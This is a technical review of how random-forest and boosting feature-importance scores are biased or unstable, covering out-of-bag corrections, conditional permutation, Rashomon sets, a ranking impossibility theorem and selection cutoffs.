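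### Measuring impurity on out-of-bag data

Impurity importance can also be corrected after training. Loecher (2020), in *Unbiased Variable Importance for Random Forests*, treats the bias as a form of overfitting, because the score evaluates each split on the same examples used to choose it. He predicted Titanic survival from sex, age, ticket class and passenger number. Impurity importance ranked passenger number third, above ticket class, even after he shuffled the numbers. Permutation importance, which uses out-of-bag data, ranked it last.

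His remedy is to measure the decrease in impurity at each split on out-of-bag data. Putting the out-of-bag shares into the Gini formula is not enough, however. Suppose that 20% of a node's training examples survived but 90% of its out-of-bag examples did. The out-of-bag impurity is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the node looks nearly pure, although its prediction is wrong for nine out of ten passengers. One of Loecher's versions adds a penalty for the disagreement:

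p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + (p − q)²,

where p is the out-of-bag share and q the training share. This simplifies to p + q − 2pq, which is the probability that a random training example and a random out-of-bag example from the node have different outcomes. Here it is 0.74. On average, splitting on a useless feature does not lower it.

Another version leaves out the penalty and corrects for the fact that small groups look purer, on average, than the population they come from. Two passengers drawn from an evenly mixed population have the same outcome half the time, so their impurity averages 0.25, while the population's is 0.5. Multiplying by N/(N − 1), where N is the number of out-of-bag examples in the node, corrects this average to 0.5. Loecher proved that this version is unbiased for useless features too.

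When he repeated the 2007 simulation, his corrected scores singled out the real feature on average, but the scores of the features with 10 and 20 categories still varied enough to produce wrong rankings in single runs. His software is also slow because it goes through the finished trees from outside the forest program. A correction by Nembrini and colleagues, which uses shuffled copies of the features, adds almost no computing time.

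### Correlated features

Even with unbiased splits, trees tend to choose features that are correlated with important ones. In *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) simulated an outcome as a weighted sum of twelve features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 4 had weights of 5, 5, 2 and 0 and pairwise correlations of 0.9. Features 5 to 8 were independent and had weights of −5, −5, −2 and 0. The remaining four had no effect.

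The first split in a tree depends only on how strongly each feature on its own is associated with the outcome. Feature 4 has no effect, but it is correlated with three features that do, so its correlation with the outcome is 0.78. Feature 5 has as large a weight as any, but its correlation with the outcome is only −0.36. When several features were candidates for the first split, the trees therefore split on features 3 and 4 more often than on features 5 and 6. Further down, where the tree has usually already split on feature 1 or 2, feature 4 adds little, and most of the advantage of features 3 and 4 disappears. They were still chosen more often than features 7 and 8, which have weights of the same size.

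Ordinary shuffling gives correlated features a second advantage because it breaks a feature's links to both the outcome and all the other features. Strobl and colleagues use a hospital study by Silber and Rosenbaum as an example. Hospitals with more surgical complications had more deaths, but the association disappeared once the researchers accounted for the severity of patients' illnesses. Shuffling complication rates across all hospitals also separates them from severity, so the score can be positive even if complications add no information beyond severity.

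Impurity importance can err in the opposite direction. Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues (2025), in *Local MDI+*, point out that when several features carry the same information, a tree usually splits early on one of them, which inflates its score and deflates the others'. These findings are compatible. Within a correlated group, a useless feature gains credit from its neighbours and an important one loses credit to them. (Which one gains can also change with the seed.)

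### Shuffling only among similar examples

The correction that Strobl and colleagues proposed in 2008 is conditional permutation: shuffle complication rates only among hospitals with similar severity. The difficulty is to decide which examples count as similar. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, describe the procedure for a feature j:

1. Test the association between feature j and every other feature, and keep those for which 1 minus the p-value exceeds a threshold.
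2. In each tree, collect all the split points on the features kept, and use them to cut the data into a grid.
3. Shuffle feature j only within the cells of the grid, and measure the loss of accuracy on the out-of-bag data as usual.

Keeping every feature in the first step would make the cells so small that the shuffle would hardly move anything. A low threshold keeps more features and moves the score towards partial importance, which is what a feature adds to all the others. A high threshold moves it towards marginal importance, which is how well the feature predicts on its own.

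Debeer and Strobl argue that neither marginal importance (a feature's association with the outcome on its own) nor partial importance (what it adds to the other features) is the right measure in general. A company that can adopt only one of two new screening tests for a disease should choose the one more strongly associated with the disease. If doctors will use the new test alongside an established one, the company should choose the one that adds more information to the established test. On this view, the high scores of correlated features count as bias only for people who want partial importance, including most researchers looking for causes.

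Several studies of conditional permutation reported long computing times and error messages with the original software, which its developers fixed in 2018. Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, found that when trees considered three or eight features per split, the conditional scores were higher for strong uncorrelated features than for equally strong correlated ones. The ordinary score errs in the opposite direction, and neither score matched the model that had generated the data. The conditional result is what one would expect of a partial score, though, since a correlated feature adds less to the others. The conditional scores of the strong uncorrelated features also varied a lot between runs, which is a serious drawback for anyone using the method to get steadier rankings.

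### Predictions where there is no data

Shuffling one of two correlated features can also create impossible examples. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy forces the model to make predictions for pregnant men. The training data contain no such cases, so the loss of accuracy partly reflects arbitrary predictions.

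Permutation importance can give a positive score to a feature that adds no information, if that feature is correlated with a useful one. In one example, a forest is trained on two features, x₁ and x₂, with a correlation of 0.9. The outcome is x₁ plus a little noise, so x₂ adds no information once x₁ is known. The forest learned this fairly well in the region covered by its 200 training points, but none of those points combine a low x₁ with a high x₂. A tree's prediction for that corner comes from whichever leaf extends into it, and that leaf's training examples have either low values of both features or high values of both. Some trees therefore predict a low outcome there and others a high one. Shuffling x₂ moves many points into such corners and changes their predictions, so x₂ gets a positive score.

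In a larger simulation with ten features and a linear outcome, five features had a weight of 1. When two of these had a correlation of 0.9, forests ranked them above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. More data removed the effect when the correlation was weak, but when it was strong, the two features still ranked too high even with 5,000 examples.

The problem also occurs in real data. Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features and compared the ordinary out-of-bag score with one that retrains the forest after each shuffle. Temperature looked important by the ordinary score but quite unimportant when the forest was retrained. An analyst selecting features with the ordinary score might have kept temperature and discarded the year.

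The harm from extrapolation depends on the model. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, compared ordinary shuffling with a restricted version on the Boston house-price data. The restricted version converts each feature to a normal distribution, predicts it from the others, shuffles only the prediction errors and converts the result back. For a linear regression with interaction terms, ordinary shuffling of one feature, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the squared error by about 220, although the variance of the prices is only 84. Restricted shuffling raised it by 0.72. The random forest's scores changed far less, because a forest's prediction is an average of outcomes in the training data and cannot fall outside their range. During the calculation of SHAP values, the regression predicted a price of −1,000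 for a house worth 8.8 (in thousands of dollars).

### What permutation importance converges to

Correlated features would cause trouble even if no combination of values were impossible. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, assumed that training data exist everywhere in the feature space and worked out what permutation importance approaches as the dataset grows. Popular software packages calculate it in three ways:

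- scikit-learn shuffles the feature in a separate test set and measures the error of the whole forest.
- ranger shuffles it in each tree's out-of-bag data and averages the errors of the single trees.
- randomForestSRC can also use out-of-bag data to measure the error of the whole forest.

The first two approach A + B + C, and the third approaches A + C, where

- A is the part of the outcome's variance that a model can no longer explain without the feature,
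- B is what A would be if the feature were independent of the others, and
- C is zero for independent features, grows with dependence and has no clear interpretation.

Hooker and Mentch's linear example shows what this does to a ranking. Take the true function in place of a fitted forest, so that extrapolation plays no part, and suppose that the correlation is 0.9. The correlated feature's A is then 0.017, half of the 0.033 that Borgonovo and colleagues calculated as its importance under restricted shuffling. The other values follow from the variance of a feature spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is 1/12 or 0.083, and from a result of Bénard and colleagues that A + B + C is twice that variance when the features' effects simply add up:

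| Feature (both with a weight of 1) | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated with another feature | 0.017 | 0.083 | 0.067 | 0.167 |
| Independent | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.167 |

The two features get the same score, although removing the independent one reduces accuracy five times as much as removing the correlated one. A is the right quantity for finding the smallest set of features that predicts well, but it makes up only a tenth of the correlated feature's score. Equal scores are reasonable here if the goal is to list everything that influences the outcome.

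Bénard and colleagues also proved that the three versions agree, up to a factor of 2, if the features are independent or their effects add up. So with enough data, changing the software can change the ranking only when features are both correlated and interacting, as they are in many real datasets.

### Dropping the feature and refitting

The direct way to estimate A is to retrain the forest without the feature and see how much the error rises. Neither forest has to predict for impossible examples. A variant, which Mentch and Hooker used in 2016, shuffles the feature in the training data before refitting, so that the two forests have the same number of features and are easier to compare. In Hooker and Mentch's simulations, these scores and a conditional score based on the known distribution of the features all gave the same ranking and lowered the scores of the two correlated features.

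Refitting requires training one new forest for every feature, so a dataset with 10,000 genes requires 10,000 forests. Each forest also takes longer to train when there are more features, and the total work grows with the square of the number of features. The score is a difference between two separately trained forests, so it also includes the variation from training each one.

Bénard and colleagues propose a faster estimate, the Sobol-MDA, which reuses the original trees. When an example reaches a split on the feature being scored, the algorithm sends it down both branches, so it can end up in several final groups. The prediction is the average outcome of the training examples that ended up in all the same groups. This removes the feature's influence without shuffling or retraining, and the computing time does not grow with the number of features. They proved that the score converges to A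 divided by the variance of the outcome.

Dropping one feature at a time gives two nearly identical features scores close to zero, even if they are the best predictors in the table, because removing just one barely reduces the model's accuracy. Hooker and Mentch consider removing or shuffling pairs of features together, and then refitting, the most reliable check they know of.

### When permutation importance is unbiased

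Permutation importance does measure the right thing under some conditions. Ramosaj and Pauly (2019), in *Asymptotic Unbiasedness of the Permutation Importance Measure in Random Forest Models*, proved this for forests that predict a numeric outcome, assuming that:

- the features are independent of one another, and at least one of them matters;
- the forest is consistent, meaning that its predictions approach the true function as the dataset grows;
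- the true function is bounded;
- each tree trains on a subsample drawn without replacement;
- the shuffle moves every value to a different example.

The expected score is then zero for a feature with no influence, whatever the number of examples or trees. For a feature that matters, the expected score approaches the average squared change in the true function when a random value replaces the feature's own. If the features' effects are additive, this limit is twice the variance of the feature's own effect, so features with stronger effects rank higher.

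A value that stays in place when a column is shuffled adds nothing to the permutation score. On average, a random shuffle leaves one value in place, however long the column is. This lowers the expected score by 25% with 4 out-of-bag examples and by 0.25% with 400, so it rarely matters in practice.

Real data usually violate the theorem's independence condition. The theorem also guarantees only the average score, not the result of a single run. In the 2007 simulation, where the features were independent, useless features averaged close to zero but often ranked first. The known guarantee for impurity importance is narrower. According to Bénard and colleagues, Scornet showed in 2020 that this score is consistent if the features are independent and their effects are additive, and ill-defined otherwise.

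### MDI+ and Local MDI+

A newer approach repairs several faults of impurity importance by rewriting the tree as a linear regression. Each split becomes a column with one value for examples that go left, another for those that go right and zero for those that never reach the split. A least-squares regression of the outcome on these columns reproduces the tree's predictions. If the regression uses only the columns from one feature's splits, the share of variance it explains (R²) is proportional to that feature's impurity importance.

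Impurity importance is an R² with three faults. It is measured on training data, has no penalty for overfitting, and represents a smooth effect with only a few coarse steps. Agarwal and colleagues introduced MDI+ in 2023 to correct all three. It fits a regression with a penalty on large coefficients, adding the feature's original values as an extra column and including the out-of-bag examples. It then scores each feature by how well the regression predicts the outcome when only that feature's columns vary, predicting each example with coefficients estimated without it.

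MDI+ gives one score per feature for the whole dataset. Local MDI+, by Liang and colleagues, gives scores for a single prediction, as SHAP does. For each feature, it multiplies the example's values in that feature's columns by their coefficients, adds up the products and averages the sums over the trees.

Liang and colleagues tested the stability of Local MDI+ on twelve public datasets. On each, they trained five random forests of 100 trees, changing only the seed. For every example, they listed the top 10% of features in each forest and counted how many different features appeared across the five lists. The count would be 10% of all features if the lists agreed perfectly and 50% if they had no overlap. They repeated this for the top 20%, 30% and 40%. Local MDI+ produced the fewest different features overall. They also ranked four methods from 1 (most stable) to 4 on each dataset. For the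 top 10%, Local MDI+ had an average rank of 1.17, against 2.42 for SHAP values. With gradient boosting, where they compared three methods, the average ranks were 1.17 and 2.25.

Average ranks show which method was steadier but not by how much. The reported ranks of Local MDI+ and SHAP values are identical to two decimals for forests of 10 and 50 trees, which is surprising for a measurement of seed noise. Forests of 100 trees are small, so the gap might narrow with more trees.

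Liang and colleagues also added the components one at a time to see which produced the stability. Including out-of-bag examples improved the average rank only from 3.08 to 2.75. Adding the original feature values improved it to 1.33, and adding the penalised regression improved it to 1.17. Most of the gain came from the original feature values, which are the same in every tree and under every seed, and little came from correcting the in-sample bias.

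Other experiments measured accuracy instead of stability. In one, 50 of 100 features were correlated, and six of those 50 determined the outcome. At very high correlations, SHAP values ranked independent noise features above those six, while Local MDI+ still ranked the six highest. In another test, Liang and colleagues kept only each example's top features and retrained the forest, and the features chosen by Local MDI+ gave the best predictions on most of the twelve datasets. For forests with at least five examples in each leaf, Local MDI+ took about 1.7 to 5 times as long per example as SHAP values on the four datasets they timed.

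## Correlated features and models that are equally accurate

The corrections in the previous section make an importance score describe one trained model more accurately. They cannot help when retraining produces an equally accurate model that uses different features.

A dataset on tumour cells might record the radius and perimeter of each cell nucleus. If nuclei were perfect circles, the perimeter would always be 6.28 times the radius, and the tests "radius over 15" and "perimeter over 94.2" would divide the patients identically. Replacing every test on radius with the matching test on perimeter would leave all the predictions unchanged but transfer all of radius's importance to perimeter. The two models would be equally accurate, so which one the analyst gets would depend on chance.

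### The Rashomon effect

Many models can predict equally well but work differently, which Breiman called the Rashomon effect. The name comes from Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues write in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) that the effect occurs in many real datasets.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, showed how to measure its effect on importance scores. The analyst picks a class of models, a reference model and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose expected error is at most ε above the reference model's. For each model in the set,

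reliance on a feature = (error with the feature scrambled) / (error with the feature intact).

A reliance of 1 means the model does not need the feature, and 2 means scrambling the feature doubles the error. Fisher and colleagues report the lowest and highest reliance in the set of models instead of one model's score.

They applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. They could not inspect COMPAS itself, so they fitted flexible models to the scores of 3,373 defendants in Florida and measured how much an accurate imitation could rely on race and sex, allowing about 10% extra error. Scrambling race and sex together multiplied the error by between 1.00 and 1.56, depending on the imitation. Scrambling age, number of priors and whether the charge was a felony multiplied it by between 1.77 and 3.61. The ranges do not overlap, so every accurate imitation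 relies more on age, priors and charge than on race and sex. This is much firmer evidence than a ranking from one model, although the 95% confidence intervals for the two ranges overlap slightly (1.00 to 1.73 and 1.62 to 3.96). Applying the result to COMPAS also requires assuming that at least one imitation relies on these features as much as COMPAS does.

By contrast, when models can predict well from either of two correlated features, such as radius and perimeter, the range for each feature is wide and the two ranges overlap. Fisher and colleagues also define a version based on conditional permutation, which usually gives ranges closer to 1.

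Giving each feature its own range of reliance hides the trade-off between features. Some good models don't rely on radius (a reliance of 1) and others don't rely on perimeter, but every good model relies on at least one of them. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) keeps this information by recording each good model's reliance on all the features together. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) has a small example that uses simulated data with 1,000 features and correlations of 0.9. In a collection of 1,000 near-optimal linear classifiers, feature 599 appeared in place of feature 600, and the two had similar importance scores.

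The Rashomon set is usually much wider than the range of models that retraining produces. It may include a forest that ignores radius, but no random seed makes an ordinary forest do that. The set's width also depends on ε, which the analyst chooses.

The Rashomon set also changes with the data. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 bootstrap samples from one artificial dataset of 124 examples, and the number of models in the set varied from ten to over ten thousand. One feature's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, where 0 means no importance. An analyst would conclude from the first sample that good models can do without the feature, and from the second that they all need it. Donnelly and colleagues therefore build a Rashomon set for each bootstrap sample, calculate the distribution of the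 feature's importance within each set, and average the distributions. This requires listing all the good models, which they could do for small single decision trees but not for ensembles.

Even a range that covers all the good models is not a confidence interval for a feature's true importance. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) tested such ranges on random forests in simulations where the analyst lacked a relevant feature. Ranges that ignored the sampling error in the importance scores never covered the true importance for all the models they were meant to cover.

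*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared the feature ranking from the single best tree with the ranking from the best 10,000 trees, using Kendall's τ, the share of feature pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. Only five datasets reached a τ of 0.7, which corresponds to 85% of pairs in the same order. The rankings agreed much better on the top five features, with a Jaccard index of at least 0.8 on 19 datasets. On one dataset, τ was 0.02 and the Jaccard index was 0.8, so most of the disagreement there probably concerned features of little importance.

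### Why boosting concentrates credit

Retraining a boosted model can shift a lot of importance between correlated features because each tree fits the errors that earlier trees left. As a simplified example, suppose features A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and each tree is replaced with a straight-line fit on the more useful feature, at a learning rate of 0.1. The "signal" in the table is the covariance between a feature and the current errors, with both features scaled to a variance of 1. In this particular dataset, A starts with a slightly stronger signal.

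| Round | Signal in A | Signal in B | Chosen feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.780 | A |
| 2 | 0.720 | 0.708 | A |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.643 | A |
| 4 | 0.583 | 0.585 | B |
| 5 | 0.531 | 0.526 | A |

Fitting A in round 1 removes 0.080 of A's signal and 0.9 × 0.080 = 0.072 of B's, because B carries most of the same information. Boosting therefore selects A for the first three rounds and then alternates between the two features. If boosting continues until no signal remains, A ends with a weight of 0.52 and B with 0.32. A's weight is 63% larger than B's, although its initial signal was less than 3% larger. The difference in weights is the initial gap in signal divided by one minus the correlation, 0.02/0.1 = 0.2. At a correlation of 0.99, boosting would select A every round until almost no signal remained. A slightly different sample of patients could put B ahead at the start and reverse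 the result.

In their work on first-mover bias, Caraker and colleagues go further and hypothesise that the first choice reinforces itself even when it is arbitrary, because the errors left by the first tree favour the feature it used. The straight-line example does not support this. If A and B both start with a signal of 0.790 and the first round picks A by chance, A's signal falls to 0.711 and B's to 0.719, so the next round favours B. Real trees cut a feature into steps and combine several features, so they may behave differently, but this needs to be tested in experiments.

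Caraker and colleagues simulated groups of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. In a single boosted model, the top feature's share of its group's importance grew steadily as they added trees. When they divided the same number of trees among independently trained models and averaged the scores, the share stayed flat. This is good evidence that sequential training causes importance to concentrate on one feature in a group.

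The other comparison is weaker evidence. A single boosted model with about 15,000 trees had less stable SHAP rankings than an ordinary tuned model. When the correlation between features was 0.95, the average Spearman correlation between runs was 0.927 for the 15,000-tree model and 0.952 for the tuned one. But the larger model was already less stable when the features were uncorrelated, at 0.955 compared with 0.972, and its prediction error was about a quarter higher. Most of the gap therefore has a cause other than correlation between features.

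Whether concentrating credit on one feature is an error depends on what the score is for. Caraker and colleagues treat it as an error because the outcome in their simulation depends equally on all five features. They acknowledge that if a model uses only feature A, a score that gives A all the credit legitimately describes that model.

### Why random forests share it

Each tree in a random forest chooses between the nearly tied features A and B independently of the other trees. If the two features are equally useful in the table, about half the trees choose A. With 500 trees, that is 250 with a standard deviation of about 11, and the ratio of A's credit to B's is typically within 10% of 1. As the forest grows, the ratio approaches 1, or some other limit if A is slightly more useful in this particular table.

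Caraker and colleagues retrained models 50 times on the same training data from the Wisconsin breast cancer dataset, where radius, perimeter and area are almost interchangeable. The average Spearman correlation between SHAP rankings was 0.922 for random forests and 0.376 for boosted models. Part of that difference arises because they searched 30 boosting configurations in each run and kept the best, so the settings changed as well as the seed. On California house prices, the forest was also more stable (0.998 compared with 0.969), but its prediction error was 13% higher.

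Sharing credit among correlated features can also mislead. If five correlated features equally share a SHAP importance of 0.40, each gets 0.08 and ranks below an unrelated feature with 0.10, so an analyst who keeps only the top features could discard the whole group. Permutation importance shrinks more than SHAP importance when features share credit. If a linear model uses only one of two identical features, shuffling that feature raises the squared error by twice the variance of its contribution. If the model gives each feature half the weight, shuffling either one raises the error by only a quarter as much.

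### No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of correlated features can have three desirable properties at once if models disagree about the order of those features. The properties are:

- **Faithful:** whenever a model gives feature j a higher score than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model.
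- **Complete:** the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

"Stable" is an all-or-nothing condition here, unlike rank stability, which is a matter of degree. The proof takes four steps:

1. Take two features, j and k, and two models, one that gives j the higher score and one that gives k the higher score.
2. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other. Suppose that it puts j above k.
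3. A stable ranking then puts j above k for the second model too.
4. A faithful ranking must put k above j for the second model, which is a contradiction.

If the ranking puts k above j instead, the same argument fails it on the first model.

Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that the logic of the result is simple. They tried to find a generalisation that covers both it and Arrow's theorem on voting, and concluded that the shared part would be "a one-line observation, not a theorem". The theorem's practical relevance depends on whether models rank the two features in opposite orders. It applies to any pair that swaps places between runs, even if the features are uncorrelated, but not to a pair that every model ranks the same way, however strongly the features are correlated.

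In Caraker and colleagues' own data, correlated features swapped order frequently only when they were also similarly important. In the breast cancer data, the largest perimeter and largest area of the nuclei have a correlation of 0.98, and their order had a flip rate of 48%, close to the maximum of about 50%. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but their flip rate was only 2% because one is clearly more important than the other. In a set of 32,581 consumer loans, the applicant's age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important and the order never became unstable. In a simulation, two features with unequal effects never swapped, even at a correlation of 0.95.

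The theorem also doesn't establish how often rankings flip. One model in a million that ranks the features differently is enough for the contradiction, but an analyst would ignore it. The flip rate is more useful, and it varies. In one simulation with correlations of 0.9, features in the same group swapped order in 48% of pairs of runs. In another with the same correlation, they swapped in 18.7%. Caraker and colleagues describe such rankings as a "coin flip", which fits only the first simulation.

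### What the proof covers

Caraker and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The project contains 305 theorems and lemmas, 80 of them with proofs of five or more lines. It also uses 16 axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. The results differ a great deal in how much they assume:

| Result | What it assumes | Status |
|---|---|---|
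| No ranking is faithful, stable and complete | Two models rank the pair in opposite orders | Proved and computer-checked |
| Such models exist | The features play identical roles in the population, the model class allows swapping them, and some model scores them differently | Proved and computer-checked |
| Random training produces both orders | As above, plus a training method that treats the features alike and almost never scores them equally | The argument that scores are almost never equal is informal |
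| Boosting favours the first feature by 1/(1 − ρ²) | Formulas for how often boosting uses each feature, and credit proportional to use | The algebra is computer-checked, but the formulas are axioms |
| Random forests share credit almost equally | Independent trees and equally useful features | Informal argument |

The second result holds because, if features j and k play identical roles in the population, swapping them in a model that favours j gives an equally accurate model that favours k. In a finite table, the two columns are never quite identical, so one ranking of j and k may be more common than the other when only the seed changes.

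Lean can check that conclusions follow from axioms, but not that XGBoost, a popular boosting program, behaves as the axioms require. The Lean work also exposed two contradictions in the original axioms, which would have made any statement provable. Caraker and colleagues repaired them and built a small example that satisfies all 14 axioms about models and importance scores, which rules out further contradictions among those 14.

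Dropping any one of the three properties removes the impossibility. Dropping completeness means allowing ties, and a tie may be the right answer. If radius and perimeter carry the same information about a tumour, calling them interchangeable describes the data better than ranking one above the other. Caraker and colleagues obtain ties by averaging scores over many separately trained models, a method they call DASH. An analyst still needs a rule for how close two scores must be to count as a tie. Such a rule can be inconsistent across pairs, because A may be too close to B to separate, and B too close to C, while A is clearly ahead of C.

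### Testing the predicted ratio

Boosting should favour the first feature chosen from a correlated group by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the features. Caraker and colleagues assume that, after the first choice, the other feature keeps only a share 1 − ρ² of its signal, the part that the first does not explain. With ρ = 0.9, that share is 0.19, so in 100 trees the first feature should get 100/1.19 ≈ 84 splits and the other about 16, a ratio of 5.26. If credit is proportional to the number of splits, the importance scores have the same ratio.

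The test ran XGBoost on 2,000 simulated examples with ten features in two groups of five, using 100 trees and 30 seeds. The table gives the ratio of split counts within a group. The "adjusted" row uses a correction for one-split trees, explained below.

| | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted, 1/(1 − ρ²) | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Adjusted prediction | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.45 | 2.07 | 2.35 |
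| Measured, one-split trees | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Measured, depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Measured, depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Measured, depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

The original formula overestimates the ratio when features are strongly correlated, which is the case that matters most. At ρ = 0.9, it predicts a ratio of 5.26, but the measured ratio was 1.99 for one-split trees and 1.30 for trees of depth 3. At ρ = 0.3, every measured ratio was above the prediction.

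The adjustment accounts for a single split capturing only part of a feature's signal. For a normally distributed feature, the best split captures 2/π, or 64%, of the variance, so the formula becomes 1/(1 − 0.64ρ²). This fits one-split trees well at high correlations but less well at low ones. The original ratio grows without limit as ρ approaches 1, whereas the adjusted one never exceeds 2.75.

The adjustment is no longer meaningful for deeper trees. More splits should capture more of the signal, so the fitted share should rise from 0.64 towards 1. Caraker and colleagues instead obtained 0.30 at depth 3 and 0.60 at depth 6. The depth-6 value implies a ratio of 1.06 at ρ = 0.3, but they measured 1.65. They did not fit the formula at depth 10, because the ratio is above 2 even when the features are only weakly correlated.

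The assumptions give several reasons for the poor fit:

- The split counts come from a competition between two features. For a group of five, the formulas would give 84 + 4 × 16 = 148 splits, but 100 one-split trees have only 100.
- The formulas let the first feature keep its full signal throughout. In the straight-line example above, its signal fell faster than its rival's.
- The derivation requires a small learning rate, but the experiment used a rate of 1.
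- Credit is only roughly proportional to splits. On the breast cancer data, the SHAP importance per split had a coefficient of variation of 0.35 for one-split trees and 0.66 for trees of depth 6.

Caraker and colleagues call the formula an order-of-magnitude prediction, which is generous at ρ = 0.95 and depth 3, where it is nearly eight times too high. The impossibility theorem does not depend on the formula. A ranking can be unstable even when the ratio is modest, because a 30% lead that passes from one feature to another reverses their order.

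### How common is it?

Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets, mostly from a standard machine-learning benchmark collection. On each dataset, they trained 20 XGBoost models that differed only in their seeds, with each tree using a random 80% of the rows and columns. They calculated SHAP importance on a fixed set of 500 examples and looked at every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5.

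For each pair, they counted how many of the 20 models put the features in the less common order. They called a dataset unstable if this minority was more than 10% for at least one pair, which means at least 3 models out of 20. (When 3 models disagree with the other 17, the flip rate over all pairs of runs is 27%.) By this definition, 52 datasets, or 68%, were unstable, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 77%. Instability was much more common with many features:

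| Number of features | Datasets | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 34 | 12 (35%) |
| 20 to 99 | 29 | 27 (93%) |
| 100 or more | 14 | 13 (93%) |

The 68% is a share of datasets, and a dataset counts if just one pair of features qualifies, even two useless features that trade places at the bottom of a long ranking. This helps explain why the share rises with the number of features, since 100 features form 4,950 pairs. Caraker and colleagues write in their introduction that the "most important feature" changes in 68% of datasets, but the survey did not measure that. It also did not examine uncorrelated pairs, so it cannot show how much of the instability comes from correlation.

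Twenty models are too few to classify a pair reliably. If the true minority share is 10%, the survey detects the pair only 32% of the time. Caraker and colleagues also quote a power of about 60%, which matches a true share of 15%. They conclude that 68% is a conservative lower bound and that the real figure is probably 75% to 85%.

This does not follow, because chance also produces false alarms. A pair with a true minority share of 5%, which should not count, has a minority of at least 3 models out of 20 about 7.5% of the time. In a dataset with 20 such pairs, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79% if the pairs are independent. Low power makes the survey miss unstable datasets with few correlated pairs, and false alarms make it overcount datasets with many, so the direction of the overall error is unknown.

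Whether importance scores are unstable on a dataset also depends on the model's settings. Caraker and colleagues repeated the analysis on eight of the datasets with three combinations of tree depth, number of trees and learning rate. The scores were unstable on five datasets with the original settings, four with deeper trees, and six with shallow trees and a high learning rate.

### Explaining one deployed model

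A bank that uses one fixed model may not need its explanations to match those of other models, because a feature ranking that is faithful to its own model is enough to explain a decision to a rejected applicant. The ranking is also reproducible if the seed and data are fixed. When Caraker and colleagues switched off all row and column sampling, XGBoost produced the same ranking all 50 times.

That reproducibility ends when the bank updates its data. In another experiment, they fixed the seed and trained each model on a different 80% of the rows, and 45 feature pairs were unstable, compared with 67 when only the seed changed. They also simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated types of income, including salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the top reason for rejection depended on which model the bank used. Each reason can be accurate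 for its own model, but an applicant who acts on one and reapplies after the next retraining may be given a different reason.

An auditor might use a feature-importance ranking to check whether a model relies on a stand-in for race. A faithful ranking correctly describes the deployed model even if training with another seed would produce a different ranking. But if several correlated features can all stand in for race, their individual ranks are easy to change without changing the predictions much, and a bank could retrain the model until each of them ranked low. For correlated groups, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting the group's total importance, which changes much less when importance shifts between its members.

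## Choosing features with a cutoff

A bank can report the total importance of a correlated group, but a laboratory that can test only 20 genes needs a list of individual features. To get one, the analyst applies a cutoff, a rule for selecting features by their scores. The simplest cutoff keeps a fixed number of features, such as the top 20. Another keeps every feature that scores at least some minimum, such as 0.01. Others keep the features that score clearly higher than useless features do.

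Even if the scores were stable, keeping the top 20 features would keep too many if only five mattered and too few if 200 did. The effect of a minimum score depends on the scale of the scores. If the software makes the impurity scores add up to 1, the average is 0.05 with 20 features and 0.0001 with 10,000, so a minimum of 0.01 might keep nearly every feature in the first table and almost none in the second. Comparing features with noise adjusts the cutoff to the table, but generating the noise adds another random step.

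### How small changes in score change the selected set

Suppose the minimum score is 0.12 and two features score 0.121 and 0.119. They are almost equally important, but only the first is selected, and a change of 0.002 in each score can reverse which one is selected.

How often this happens depends on how far a feature's mean score lies from the cutoff, compared with how much the score varies between runs. If the mean is d standard deviations above the cutoff and the scores are roughly normal, a run selects the feature with probability p = Φ(d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two independent runs disagree when one selects the feature and the other does not, so

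probability of disagreement = 2p(1 − p).

| Distance from the cutoff (d) | Probability that two runs disagree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 43% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.3% |

The figures are the same for features below the cutoff. Adding them up over all features gives the expected number of differences between two lists. If ten features lie half a standard deviation from the cutoff and all the others are far away, two runs will differ on about four features on average.

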